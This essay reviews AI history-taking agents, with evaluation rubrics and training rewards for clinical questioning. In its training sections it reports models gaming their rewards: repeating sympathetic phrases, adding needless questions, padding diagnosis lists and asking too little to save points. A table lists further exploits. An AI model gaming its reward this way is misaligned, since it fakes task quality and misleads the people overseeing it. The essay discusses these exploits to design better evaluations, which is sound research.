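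The study appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2026, as Google announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). News reports of the published version give more corrections than the March preprint. In the preprint, supervisors made remarks to three patients. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE for placing a past operation in the future. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, the chatbot made something up in one conversation, and clinical information was added in five. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the total at "as many as six".

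The six is probably the sum of the one and the five, with "as many as" allowing for an overlap. The preprint's count may be lower because it includes only remarks made during the chat or as it ended. Supervisors also talked to each patient immediately afterwards to clarify information and correct errors, and the published count may include what they added then. This is a guess, but the two versions don't conflict about safety stops. The higher figure is the safer assumption for anyone planning to use such a system without a supervisor. It means a doctor had something to correct or add in about one chat in 16.

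One of the patients' own doctors rated a chat as "somewhat harmful". Hits Radio reports that AMIE had listed cancer as a possible diagnosis, which made the patient anxious. No safety stop was necessary, but the example shows that what an agent says at the end of a calm, polite interview can still upset someone.

### What the diagnoses show

Eight weeks after each appointment, three doctors used the patient's records to establish the final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's suggestions. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis first in 55 of the 98 cases (56%) and in its top three in 73 (75%). The diagnosis was on AMIE's list, which could include up to seven conditions, in 88 cases (90%).

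The records weren't fully independent of AMIE, because the doctors who wrote them had received its suggestions before the appointment. The doctors filled in a survey for 60 cases. They had read the transcript in 44 of these, and in more than half of those 44 they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so an early suggestion from AMIE could have influenced it. AMIE was also accurate, though slightly less so, in the 46 cases where a test did confirm the diagnosis, so this influence probably doesn't explain most of the result.

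Accurate diagnoses are also weak evidence of good questioning. Brodeur and colleagues recorded AMIE's list of possible diagnoses after every turn. In the conversations where AMIE eventually ranked the right diagnosis first, the list was already much more accurate after the first turn than in the others, and it improved as the patient answered more questions. In the other conversations, the list was about as accurate at the end as at the start. Yet AMIE's confidence rose by a similar amount in both groups. An examiner who looked only at the final diagnosis would credit AMIE's questions for many cases that were easy from the start.

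The failed conversations are more useful for judging the interviewer. They show that an agent can keep asking sensible-sounding questions without getting closer to the answer, and that AMIE's rising confidence was an unreliable sign that it had asked enough questions.

### Nearly perfect marks

Three doctors graded each of the 98 conversations, and the table shows how many conversations received each middle mark.

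| Item | Very favourable | Favourable | Neither | Unfavourable | Not rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting complaint | 97 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Systems review | 96 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Past illnesses | 83 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Family history | 43 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 43 |
| Medicines | 81 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Gathering information | 84 | 11 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Few trainees would get marks this high, but the marks should be read with caution. The eight doctors who gave them were co-authors of the paper, and the grading form told them that the interviewer was an AI. They graded no interviews by humans, so we don't know how a nurse or a paper questionnaire would have scored. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) acknowledges that, without a controlled comparison, the study can't show how much AMIE improves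 on the clinic's usual practice. The title of Google's October announcement suggests that AI could improve relationships between patients and doctors, but this is based on participants' opinions rather than a measured improvement.

Live Well News reports that doctors who had read AMIE's transcript found it helpful for preparing in 33 of 44 visits. In interviews, doctors compared AMIE's transcripts and summaries to the work of a third-year medical student, and said the summaries often had more detail than the clinic's normal notes.

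When almost every conversation gets the top mark, the form can't show whether an interview was very good or just adequate, or whether a new version of the agent is better than the last. Halfway through the study, for instance, the researchers replaced the model behind AMIE with a faster one because the replies had become slow. They expected the quality to fall only slightly, but even a noticeable change in the wording of questions might not have affected marks this high.

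In 43 conversations, the graders left the family history item unrated because they decided AMIE didn't need to ask about the patient's family. This is the only place in the results where the form allowed for a question that wasn't worth asking. But an interviewer gets no credit for skipping the question, and would lose nothing by asking it of every patient.

### What patients thought

Patients graded four of the same items as the doctors, including empathy and how well AMIE understood their concerns. They gave lower marks than the doctors did on all four, although most were still favourable. Brodeur and colleagues cite a review that found doctors' and patients' opinions of the same consultation are largely unrelated. Patients are probably better at judging whether they felt listened to, and doctors at judging whether the history was complete.

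The biggest concern was trust. Fewer than half of the patients thought AMIE would keep their information confidential, and fewer than half found it honest and trustworthy. Most of the others had no strong view, since under 10% rated AMIE unfavourably on any questionnaire item. In interviews, patients wanted to know more about how their data reached the doctor.

The actors in the earlier study had given AMIE much better marks for trust. An actor describing someone else's illness has no secrets to protect and so risks nothing by trusting the interviewer. Simulated patients are therefore poorly suited to testing whether an agent asks permission properly, and this is even more true of language models playing patients than of human actors.

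### When more questions mean a better score

Doctors who supervised the Boston chats praised AMIE for redirecting "unfocused narratives toward key clinical details". Marvel and colleagues, in a study of family doctors, treated redirection as the main problem at the start of a visit. The supervisors may still be right, because a patient who has already listed every concern might need help getting to the point. But to judge a redirection, an examiner has to know when it happened, and a form that only records whether the interviewer covered each heading doesn't show this.

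Scoring by coverage also rewards an interviewer for asking a lot of questions. Suppose a case has ten hidden facts and 40 reasonable questions, ten of which would each uncover a different fact. An agent that picks ten questions at random will find 2.5 facts on average, for a score of 25%. An agent that asks all 40 will score 100%, although it has shown no judgement in choosing them and few real people would stay to the end.

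Deducting points for each question can prevent this, but only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose each fact is worth 10 points and a question picked at random has a one in four chance of uncovering one, so it earns 2.5 points on average. With a penalty of 1 point per question, the agent would still do best by asking all 40. Once the penalty exceeds 2.5 points, random questions lower the score on average, and the agent has to choose questions with a better than average chance of uncovering a fact.

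A limit on the number of questions is simpler and easier to explain to examiners. Tests such as MAQuE limit the number of rounds instead, which lets an agent pack five questions into each message. The limit should therefore apply to separate questions, so that "Any vomiting, blurred vision or weakness?" counts as three.

Even with a limit, some facts should count more than others. Scorers should list in advance the facts that could change what happens next, and report separately how many of them the agent found.

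### When a model does the grading

Tu and colleagues also had a model judge grade conversations on four of the PACES items. Its marks matched the specialists' about as well as the specialists' marks matched each other's. A judge probably can't do better when the specialists are the standard, but its marks could still be wrong. If specialists give higher marks for long, fluent messages, a judge that closely matches them will do the same.

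HealthBench, which Handler and colleagues used, has thousands of specific criteria that doctors wrote for individual health conversations, rather than a few general items. For example, a criterion might be that the reply should ask how long a child has had a fever. Each criterion is worth positive or negative points, and a grading model decides whether the reply meets it. One group of conversations tests context-seeking, meaning whether the model being tested asks for important information that is missing.

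Specific criteria are easier to grade consistently because a judge can usually point to the sentence that meets them. A judge can also deduct points for a needless question, if the doctor who wrote the criteria anticipated it. But HealthBench grades only one reply in each conversation, so it can test whether a model asks a good question at that point, but not whether it uses the answer, avoids repeating itself or stops in time. GPT-4's interviews with the child avatars show that these are separate skills.

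A judge may also share the weaknesses of the model it grades. In the Boston study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which belongs to the same model family as AMIE, graded the conversations turn by turn. This overlap matters more when the judge decides whether a question was leading than when it only compares a list with a known diagnosis, because a model that misses a presupposition when writing a question may also miss it when grading one.

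The best way to check the judge is to test it on transcripts with known faults. A researcher can take a good interview, change "How are you sleeping?" to "You're sleeping all right, aren't you?", and see whether the mark for leading questions falls while the others stay the same. Making the question longer and more sympathetic without changing what it asks should not affect that mark. These checks take little effort, and they avoid the problem of near-perfect marks because the researcher decides how many faults there are. Any comparison with people's marks should report kappa for each item separately.

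### A rubric for the four norms

The rubric below illustrates how to score the four norms from a transcript. An examiner gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each.

| Norm | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start open | The first question is closed | The first question is open, but the agent doesn't ask about other concerns before narrowing down | The agent opens broadly, asks about other concerns, then narrows down |
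| Avoid leading | Two or more questions push an answer or assume something the person hasn't said | One question does this | No question does this |
| Ask permission | The agent raises a sensitive subject without a reason or a choice, or avoids one that matters | It gives a reason or an easy way to refuse, but not both | It gives both |
| Ask with a purpose | Three or more questions are repeats or couldn't change the advice | One or two are | None are |

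The agent may ask up to ten separate questions in six messages, and loses a point for each extra question. The total can't fall below zero. An ordinary yes/no question may lean slightly toward one answer, but this doesn't count as leading, because otherwise almost no interview could get full marks. The examiner should judge a question's purpose by what the agent knew when it asked, not by the answer it got.

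The examiner scores coverage separately. Take the woman with headaches again, and suppose her written case contains ten facts that she hasn't yet mentioned:

- The headaches come on in the afternoon at work.
- They started when her blood pressure tablets changed.
- They don't wake her at night.
- She takes painkillers most days.
- She sleeps badly.
- She drinks several glasses of wine most evenings.
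- She is afraid of having a brain tumour, as her aunt did.
- She hasn't vomited.
- Her vision isn't blurred.
- Her arms aren't weak.

Two invented agents each send her six messages. The numbers show how many of the ten facts each message uncovers.

| Message | First agent | Facts | Second agent | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Do they come on at a particular time of day, and do they wake you at night?" | 2 | "Tell me about the headaches." | 2 |
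| 2 | "Any vomiting, blurred vision or weakness in your arms?" | 3 | "Is there something else you'd like help with?" | 2 |
| 3 | "Which medicines do you take, and have any changed recently?" | 2 | "Alcohol in the evening can cause headaches and poor sleep. Could I ask about that, or would you rather skip it?" | 1 |
| 4 | "You don't drink much, do you?" | 0 | "Which medicines do you take, including any you buy yourself?" | 1 |
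| 5 | "How tall are you, and what's your blood group?" | 0 | "Do the headaches wake you at night?" | 1 |
| 6 | "How well do you sleep?" | 1 | A summary, then "What have I got wrong or left out?" | 0 |

The first agent asks 11 separate questions. It starts with a closed one, and its question about alcohol is leading and gives no reason or choice. The woman replies "Not really", so the wine never comes up. The agent also asks for her height and blood group, which couldn't change the advice. The second agent asks six questions and breaks none of the norms.

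| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Start open | 0 | 2 |
| Avoid leading | 1 | 2 |
| Ask permission | 0 | 2 |
| Ask with a purpose | 1 | 2 |
| Questions over the limit | −1 | 0 |
| **Manner (out of 8)** | **1** | **8** |
| **Facts uncovered (out of 10)** | **8** | **7** |
| Danger signs checked (out of 3) | 3 | 0 |

The first agent scored higher on coverage of the facts, by 8 to 7, but the second scored higher on manner, by 8 to 1. Neither score alone is enough to rank them. The second agent found out about the wine and the fear of a tumour, which the first missed, but it never checked for vomiting, blurred vision or weakness. Adding the scores would hide this, because the second agent's total of 15 out of 18 looks excellent even though the agent skipped every danger sign.

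The coverage score also depends on how the examiner treats compound questions. The woman answered the first agent's question about vomiting, vision and weakness with a single "No". If the examiner counts that as ruling out only one symptom, the agent has uncovered six facts instead of eight and checked one danger sign instead of three. The second agent would then be ahead on coverage as well. Many simulated patients answer each part of a compound question separately, so an agent tested only with them might never lose points for asking compound questions.

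The second agent could have uncovered all ten facts and kept its manner score of 8. In its fifth message, it could have said that some headaches need urgent care and asked four short, numbered questions about waking at night, vomiting, blurred vision and weak arms. That would have brought its total to nine questions, which is within the limit.

The limit of ten questions is arbitrary, and examiners should set the limit for each case before reading any transcripts. An emergency calls for far fewer questions, while a patient with several long-standing illnesses may need more than ten. The item on permission also needs adjusting for cases of partner violence, where an agent that offers information instead of asking should get full marks.

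## Prompting and training models to ask better questions

A developer who wants a model to ask better questions can write better instructions or train the model to earn a higher score. Instructions take little effort to write and are easy to change. Training can change behavior that instructions don't, but the model learns whatever raises the score, including behavior its designers didn't intend.

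### What a longer prompt changes

In *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking*, Thawinwisan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what instructions alone can do. They built a history-taking chatbot on Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and wrote two prompts for it. The minimal prompt told the chatbot to interview the patient, ask one question at a time and end when appropriate. The detailed prompt also told it what order to cover topics in: first the reason for the visit and the main symptom, then other symptoms and questions that would distinguish between possible diagnoses, and finally past illnesses, treatment, family history, smoking and alcohol.

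The researchers ran each prompt with and without the model's reasoning mode. Six volunteers with no medical training played the patients in 66 written cases. Each case had a list of facts, and three physicians checked which of them the chatbot had asked about. The volunteers also used Ubie, a Japanese symptom checker with fixed multiple-choice questions.

| | All facts | Main symptom | Past illnesses | Family history |
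|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed prompt, reasoning | 72.3% | 79.0% | 93.0% | 98.2% |
| Detailed prompt, no reasoning | 59.8% | 77.3% | 36.0% | 7.1% |
| Minimal prompt, reasoning | 60.5% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 58.9% |
| Minimal prompt, no reasoning | 54.0% | 60.4% | 45.6% | 21.4% |
| Fixed choices (Ubie) | 51.1% | 62.6% | 94.7% | 3.6% |

Without reasoning, the detailed prompt made the chatbot more thorough about the main symptom but less likely to reach the family history. The researchers ended every interview after 15 turns and didn't tell the chatbot about the limit. It seems to have stayed on the early items until its turns ran out, whereas with reasoning it moved on in time. This may also be why GPT-4o-Mini's coverage fell when Gong and colleagues told it to cover the usual headings.

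Reasoning had the opposite effect in the tests by Feng and colleagues, making models settle on a diagnosis too soon. This chatbot never had to name a diagnosis, so it may have used the extra reasoning for the interview instead.

The chatbot mostly asked about the topics listed in the prompt. For social history, the detailed prompt mentioned only smoking and alcohol, but the physicians' lists also included topics such as work. Even the best version covered only 45% of the social history facts on those lists. A developer who writes a long prompt should therefore check what it leaves out.

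The physicians recorded whether the chatbot asked about each fact, but not how it asked. One researcher did count repeated questions, finding them in 4 of 66 interviews with the detailed prompt and reasoning, and in 10 of 66 with neither. The best evidence on wording is still the study of child interviewing, in which adding a few examples to the prompt led GPT-4 to write far more open invitations.

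### How ALFA works

ALFA trains a model to recognise what makes one question better than another. *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions* (Li, Mun and colleagues, 2025) divides the quality of a question into six attributes. Any question should be clear, focused on a specific gap, and answerable by the person. A clinical question should also be medically accurate, relevant to the diagnosis, and free of suggestive wording that could bias the diagnosis. The researchers took these attributes partly from work on clinical communication, including a textbook by the team that wrote the Calgary-Cambridge guide.

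The questions came from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people describe a medical problem and get replies from other users, some of whom are verified clinicians. The researchers collected about 17,000 exchanges and used 4,463 of the follow-up questions for training.

A large Llama model then rewrote each question twice for each attribute, once to make it better and once to make it worse, while keeping everything else the same. The original and its two rewrites make three pairs, so 4,463 questions and six attributes produce about 80,000 pairs. For each pair, GPT-4o picked the question that was better on that attribute. The researchers discarded the 13.9% of pairs where its choice didn't match the intended one. Rewrites for clarity failed this check most often.

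The researchers then tried two methods of preference training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the model so that it favours the better question in each pair. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) first uses the pairs to train a separate reward model that can score any question. The question-asking model then writes new questions and learns from their scores.

The last step combines the six attributes. The simplest way is to put all the pairs into one training set. The researchers also tried training six reward models, one per attribute, and averaging their weights, the numbers that determine what a model does. They did the same with six question-writing models.

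### Where the improvement came from

The researchers tested the models on 302 multiple-choice questions based on other cases from the forum. OpenAI's o1 wrote the questions, and medical annotators agreed with 88.6% of its answers. The trained model questioned a simulated patient in MediQ, while a separate Llama model decided when to stop and chose the answer. The table shows how often the Llama model chose correctly when the question-asking model had 3 billion or 8 billion weights.

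| Training | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the standard training | 73.5% | 72.5% |
| Imitating the forum's questions | 79.0% | 85.1% |
| Pairs labelled only "better" and "worse" | 83.8% | 85.8% |
| ALFA with six attributes | 87.7% | 88.1% |

ALFA raised the 8B model from 219 correct answers to 266, which cut its errors by more than half. But imitating the forum's questions alone brought it to 257, so the rest of the method added only nine more. The 3B model gained much more from the attributes.

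Without the attribute against biased wording, the 3B model's accuracy fell from 87.7% to 81.8%, or by 18 of 302 answers. Leaving out any other attribute lowered the number of correct answers by 8 to 11. This is only limited support for the clinical norm against leading questions, because a gap of 18 is near the limit of what chance could produce, and the largest of six differences is likely to be an overestimate. Each version also has only one reported score, so we don't know how much a second training run would change it. The attribute probably helped, but these results don't show that it mattered more than the others.

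The result also doesn't show that neutral questions get truer answers, because there was no real patient for a leading question to sway. The attribute more likely helped by keeping the questions from focusing on one disease. For example, a version trained only on the three general attributes asked a question that mentioned "mono" (glandular fever). Naming a disease narrows what the patient is asked about and also suggests that disease to the model choosing the answer.

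### Winning 98% of comparisons

The researchers also used GPT-4o to compare the trained models' questions with the untrained models'. Both versions below are 3B models trained with PPO.

| What the researchers averaged | Comparisons won | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Six reward models | 98.0% | 84.4% |
| Six question-writing models | 64.8% | 86.8% |

The difference in diagnosis is only seven cases and could be due to chance. Even so, questions that won nearly every comparison should have led to clearly better diagnoses.

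Li and colleagues give two explanations. First, the simulated patient's record contains only what people on the forum had asked about, so a better question may get no answer. This is plausible, and it would hurt a model most when its questions differed most from the forum's. Second, the model choosing the answers got only 86.8% right even when it saw the whole record. The researchers treat that score as an upper limit, but the best ALFA versions reached about 88%, so the limit doesn't explain why the 98% version did worse.

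The model may also have learned GPT-4o's preferences, since GPT-4o filtered the training pairs and later judged which questions were better. A reward model trained on the pairs GPT-4o kept would reflect some of those preferences, and PPO trains the model to produce whatever the reward model scores highly.

However, medical annotators also gave this version a win rate of 86.3%, so its popularity can't be a quirk of GPT-4o. Their win rates for the different versions correlated almost perfectly with GPT-4o's (0.99), though only a handful of versions were compared and a single very popular one could account for much of the correlation. The more likely problem is that people and GPT-4o both prefer questions that look thorough, whether or not they uncover the deciding fact.

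One of the winning questions may show what this taste is. A woman had asked why her husband woke up drenched in sweat. The 98% version began with whether he could describe the sensation, followed by "Is it a deep, intense heat or more of a mild warmth?" and a question about whether he sweated all over or only in certain areas. The annotators ranked this version best, but a clinical examiner would probably object that the two closed questions spoiled the open one. That version also left out the husband's antidepressant and ADHD medicine, both of which can cause sweating.

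### What ALFA leaves out

ALFA's focus attribute conflicts with the norm of opening with broad questions. In the paper's example, "Do you have a family history of breast cancer?" is the better question and "Has anyone in your family been sick?" is the worse one. Specific questions suit the forum's detailed posts but not a message as vague as "I feel awful", so the training pairs would have to rank broad questions higher at the start of a conversation and specific ones higher later.

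Asking permission isn't one of the six attributes, so a question about drinking gets no credit for giving a reason or letting the person skip it. A judge looking for focus might prefer the blunter version. This would be fairly easy to fix within the method. The rewriting model could produce two versions of a sensitive question, with and without a reason and the option to skip, and the pair would go into the training set like any other.

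Teaching a model when not to ask is harder because every ALFA pair compares one question with another. None includes a case where the better response is to give the advice and ask nothing. Zhang and colleagues did compare asking with answering directly when they trained models to clarify, and combining their pairs with ALFA's seems a sensible next step.

### Rewarding the facts in a doctor's notes

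In *Note2Chat*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) reward whole interviews, using hospital notes as the answer key. They took the notes of 4,972 patients, covering ten conditions including heart failure and pneumonia, and used GPT-4o to turn each into an invented doctor-patient conversation. They trained a small Qwen model to imitate these conversations, had it interview a simulated patient, and then trained it again on its own best interviews.

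For the preference training, the model interviewed each patient 15 times, and each interview got a score:

Score = recall + (recall ÷ best recall) × (1 − rank ÷ 5) − length penalty

Recall is the share of the note's findings that the interview uncovered, and best recall is the highest share any interview reached. Rank is the position of the correct diagnosis in the model's list of five. Suppose an interview uncovers half the findings, the best interview uncovers 60%, and the correct diagnosis comes second. The score before the length penalty is 0.5 + 0.83 × 0.6, or 1.0. If the correct diagnosis isn't on the list, the score is zero. Multiplying by recall means a lucky guess after two questions earns very little.

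Training on these scores lengthened the interviews from 15.8 turns to 27.5, despite the penalty. Recall rose from 39% to 55%, but the number of findings per question fell. The model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 62.0% of cases, compared with 62.8% before training, so the extra findings didn't improve its diagnoses.

The researchers' other version scores each turn separately. A question scores 1 if it uncovers a new finding and 0 if it doesn't, and a diagnosis scores recall × (1 − rank ÷ 5). Before each turn, the model also writes a summary of the conversation and a plan. This version took only 17.3 turns and ranked the correct diagnosis first in 70.0% of cases. GPT-4o did so in 49.0% of cases and took 22.9 turns, but it hadn't been trained on these ten conditions. In a comparison on 20 cases, Zhou and colleagues found that their model did about as well as a practising clinician.

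The turn-by-turn reward gives the model no reason to ask broad questions, because a question that uncovers four findings earns the same 1 as a question that uncovers one. It can also keep the model asking questions after the diagnosis is obvious, because a diagnosis always earns less than 1, while a question certain to uncover another finding earns 1. If the doctor's note leaves out the patient's worries, the model earns nothing for asking about them.

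Neither version is penalized for poorly worded questions. In a sample interview, the model trained on whole conversations asked a simulated patient about "fever, chills, nausea, vomiting, or difficulty breathing" in one question, although the patient had mentioned feeling feverish in the first message. The patient answered nearly every part, which a real person might not have done.

### Penalising individual turns

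The Chinese company Baichuan uses a different system for its medical model. Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Baichuan-M3* that a model given one score for a whole interview can inflate its coverage with redundant questions. Their method, SPAR, therefore also penalizes individual turns. A model judge scores the whole interview against a clinical rubric, and a second check looks for faults in each turn, such as repetition or a safety risk. A faulty turn gets only a fraction of the interview's score, for example about 0.1 of it for repetition and 0.9 for stiff phrasing.

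Training then compares each turn with the average score, before penalties, of several attempts at the same case. Suppose that average is 0.6 and one interview scores 0.7. Its ordinary turns count as 0.7, so training makes them more likely. A stiffly worded turn counts as 0.63, which is still above average. A repeated question counts as 0.07, so training strongly discourages it even though the interview was good overall. This improves on Note2Chat's length penalty, which applies to useful and useless questions alike.

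On ScanBench, a test the team built from 303 cases, Baichuan-M3 scored 74.9 for its questioning. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, scored 12.4 points lower, and experienced hospital doctors scored over 20 points lower. But the questioning score measures how much of a checklist, about 29 items per case, gets covered, which favours long interviews. The gap on safety questions, where Baichuan-M3 scored 75.8 and the doctors 40.1, is harder to dismiss because most of those questions are necessary.

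Baichuan's simulated patients are passive, which gives the model little chance to learn the value of open questions. An earlier simulator included patients who volunteered information, but the team dropped them because they made training unstable. In a quarter of training sessions, though, the patient interrupts with a question, often an anxious one.

### Putting a price on information

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) uses simulations in which the best possible interview can be calculated exactly, so researchers can see how a reward distorts a model's questions. Each finding is either present or absent. The model earns points for choosing the right action and loses 0.03 points for each question it asks.

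Rewarding only the outcome raised the model's average score on acute chest and abdominal problems from 0.251 to 0.285. But the model went from 2.5 questions per case to 1.8, when the ideal was about 3.9. It could save points in every case by asking less, and it lost points for missing an emergency only in rare cases. Its score on high-risk cases fell, although the test had only two. The same pattern appeared with requests for repeat prescriptions. A model that had learned careful questioning from examples dropped from 2.8 questions to 1.3. Its overall score rose, but its score on the seven high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to 0.032.

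The researchers then added a reward for information gain, multiplied by a number that sets how much the gain counts. In a task about blood thinner doses, a useful question reduced uncertainty by about 0.33 on their scale, or roughly half a bit.

| Price of information | What a useful question earns | What it costs | Average questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.03 | 2.7 |
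| 0.2 | 0.066 | 0.03 | 4.1 |

With a penalty of 0.1 per question, the model asked close to the ideal average of about 2.8 questions, but its overall score was slightly lower than with no reward for information at all. This was because it had learned roughly how many questions to ask overall, but not which patients needed them. It asked only one question in 62% of interviews, so it must have asked more than five on average in the rest. The best penalty also varies from task to task, because it depends on how much a typical question reveals.

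*PCQC* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model by rewarding questions that point to the correct diagnosis. At each step, the model writes four possible questions and a simulated patient answers all of them. A second model, whose weights don't change, estimates how likely the correct diagnosis is after each answer, and training favours the questions with above-average estimates. This lets the model learn even from questions it never used in the interview. It averaged 63.1% accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice cases while asking roughly 1.5 questions, compared with 58.7% and roughly 2.3 questions for a model rewarded only for the final answer.

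This is efficient, but it could undermine two clinical norms. A question that rules out a danger the patient doesn't have will often do little to support the correct diagnosis, so it scores low. And because the second model is given the question as well as the answer, a question that names the right disease might score well just for naming it, which would encourage leading questions. Li and colleagues didn't test for this.

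### A reward for the four norms

No system described here rewards all four norms, so it is worth sketching a reward that would. The definitions could come from the examiner's rubric for the four norms, and the weights are only illustrative:

Reward = value of the advice + 0.1 × share of the person's concerns raised before the first closed question − 0.2 × leading questions − 0.3 × sensitive subjects raised without a reason and a choice − 0.03 × separate questions

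Training would teach a model shortcuts for raising every part of this reward. *Doctor-R1* (2025) reports that a medical model trained with an eight-part reward repeated sympathetic phrases early in training to raise its empathy score. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained against a small judge learned to add unnecessary clarifying questions. A length-based reward led to new shortcuts, though a much stronger judge was harder to exploit. Rewards for final answers are no less vulnerable. The models in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) added rare diseases to every list and gave diagnoses vague enough to match many conditions, until the researchers penalised both.

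| Part of the reward | How a model could game it | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the advice | Tell everyone to see a doctor | Deduct points for needless referrals |
| Concerns raised early | Repeat "Anything else?" to a simulated patient who never tires of it | Use some patients who lose patience |
| Leading questions | Stop asking yes/no questions about danger signs, or put the hint in a remark before the question | Penalise missed dangers, and judge the whole message |
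| Sensitive subjects | Never raise them, or get blanket permission at the start | Include cases where the sensitive fact changes the advice, and require the agent to name the subject |
| Separate questions | Stop after one, or hide several in one sentence | Penalise missed dangers, and count every part |

The penalty for sensitive subjects can teach the model to avoid them if the judge makes too many mistakes. Suppose that knowing how much someone drinks improves the advice by 0.1 on average. A considerate question about it then gets a reward of 0.1 − 0.03 = 0.07, and a blunt one gets 0.07 − 0.3 = −0.23, so the model should learn to ask considerately. But if the judge mistakes 30% of considerate questions for blunt ones, their average reward falls by 0.09 to −0.02, and the model does best by never asking about alcohol. With these weights, that happens once the judge is wrong about more than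 23% of considerate questions.

A smaller penalty works better here. With a penalty of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the considerate question earns 0.04 under the same unreliable judge, and the blunt one still loses 0.03 if the judge always catches it. Doctor-R1 uses vetoes, so a serious fault overrides good marks elsewhere. That is sensible for dangerous medical advice, but a veto for failing to ask permission would give the model even more reason not to ask questions at all.

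Baichuan has a useful way to catch tricks that nobody predicted, although the team describes using it to train the model to give advice, not to interview. A program searches high-scoring replies for hidden faults and drafts new rules against them, which human experts check. A rule is added to the reward only if the model often breaks it, and is removed once the model stops breaking it. For interviews, the experts could start with the highest-scoring transcripts in which the agent asked only one question or never raised a sensitive subject.

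Murphy and Saenz also leave the extra reward for information out of their final test, so a model can't score well there just by collecting it. A developer using the four-norm reward could similarly test the finished model with people who haven't seen the rubric. The developer could ask them privately beforehand what they want help with and what they would rather not discuss, then compare their answers with what the agent found out and how it asked.

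## Which norms hold outside medicine

The examiner's rubric and the four-norm reward are both based on the assumption that an agent should question people as a good doctor does. That assumption is easiest to defend when the agent is doing a doctor's job. Most agents do other work, such as writing code, planning trips, keeping people company or collecting opinions, where a question that would be careless in a clinic can be the right one to ask.

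### What makes the norms right in a clinic

Doctors owe their patients a duty of care, so they must act in the patient's interest and can lose their licence if they don't. This duty gives them some right to raise subjects the patient would rather avoid. A general agent's duty of care is weaker. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. But OpenAI writes these rules itself, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" them. Doctors answer to a professional regulator, whereas Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International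 Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that little independent guidance exists for writing such documents. An agent backed only by its developer's promise of care has less right to pry than a doctor does, so it has a greater need for permission.

A doctor and patient also share an aim, which gives the patient a good reason to answer truthfully. A coding agent and its user usually share an aim too, but a companion app and its user may not if the app's operator earns more when people keep talking. Survey researchers want data, while respondents mostly want to finish.

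A doctor knows which facts matter, and the patient often doesn't. In other work, this knowledge is divided between the agent and the user. An agent planning a birthday dinner may know more than the user about restaurants, but only the user knows which two cousins aren't speaking to each other. The user may also still be deciding what they want, in which case there is no right answer for the agent to uncover.

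Doctors have good reason to ask about unlikely dangers because a mistake can seriously harm a patient. Most requests to a chatbot don't carry that risk, and a user who gets the wrong answer can say so. Agents that spend money or delete files are an exception.

A doctor can act on the answer by ordering a test or changing a prescription. A coding agent can likewise change the program as soon as the user replies. A companion agent can offer little more than attention and a helpline number, and a survey interviewer isn't supposed to solve the respondent's problems. WHO tells clinicians not to ask about partner violence unless help is available, and the same reasoning limits what an agent that can't help should ask.

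### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidance on clarifying questions, and both generally want the model to attempt an answer first.

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. The model should look for the missing detail in the conversation, in the user's files or on the web before asking the user. It should usually attempt the task and mention what would improve the result. Instead of asking a trivial question, it should state an assumption that the user can correct.

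Two of the examples look almost identical but have opposite answers. When someone asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume Rochester, New York, and offer to correct that if the user meant another one. When someone asks for the Giants' roster, it should ask which of three teams they mean, unless it remembers that they support one of them. This is probably because the Rochester in New York is the larger one, so the guess will usually be right, whereas none of the three teams is an obvious guess.

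OpenAI wanted the model to ask questions before helping to write a Valentine's card, because a generic card wouldn't be much use. The recommended reply contains three questions: an open one about what the user has in mind, a choice between romantic, funny or both, and one about "any special memories". A clinical examiner would object to the narrow options, the word "any" and the number of questions. But the user can reread the message and answer whichever parts they like, and a missed answer only makes the card duller.

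The October 2026 revision replaced this text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in practice. Under the new text, the model should cover the plausible readings of an ambiguous request where it can, and seek clarification as needed. It should also check when it expects that the person might not stand by the request on reflection, such as when they are about to send an angry email they may regret. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If that is also true of the examples on clarification, it is a serious weakness, because a model needs more help with cases harder than Rochester, such as when its guess is probably right but a mistake would waste an afternoon.

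*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, relies more on inference. It asks Claude to find the most plausible interpretation of a request, reading it "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. It also asks Claude to respect standards that users might not think to mention, even when asked, such as staying in the same programming language.

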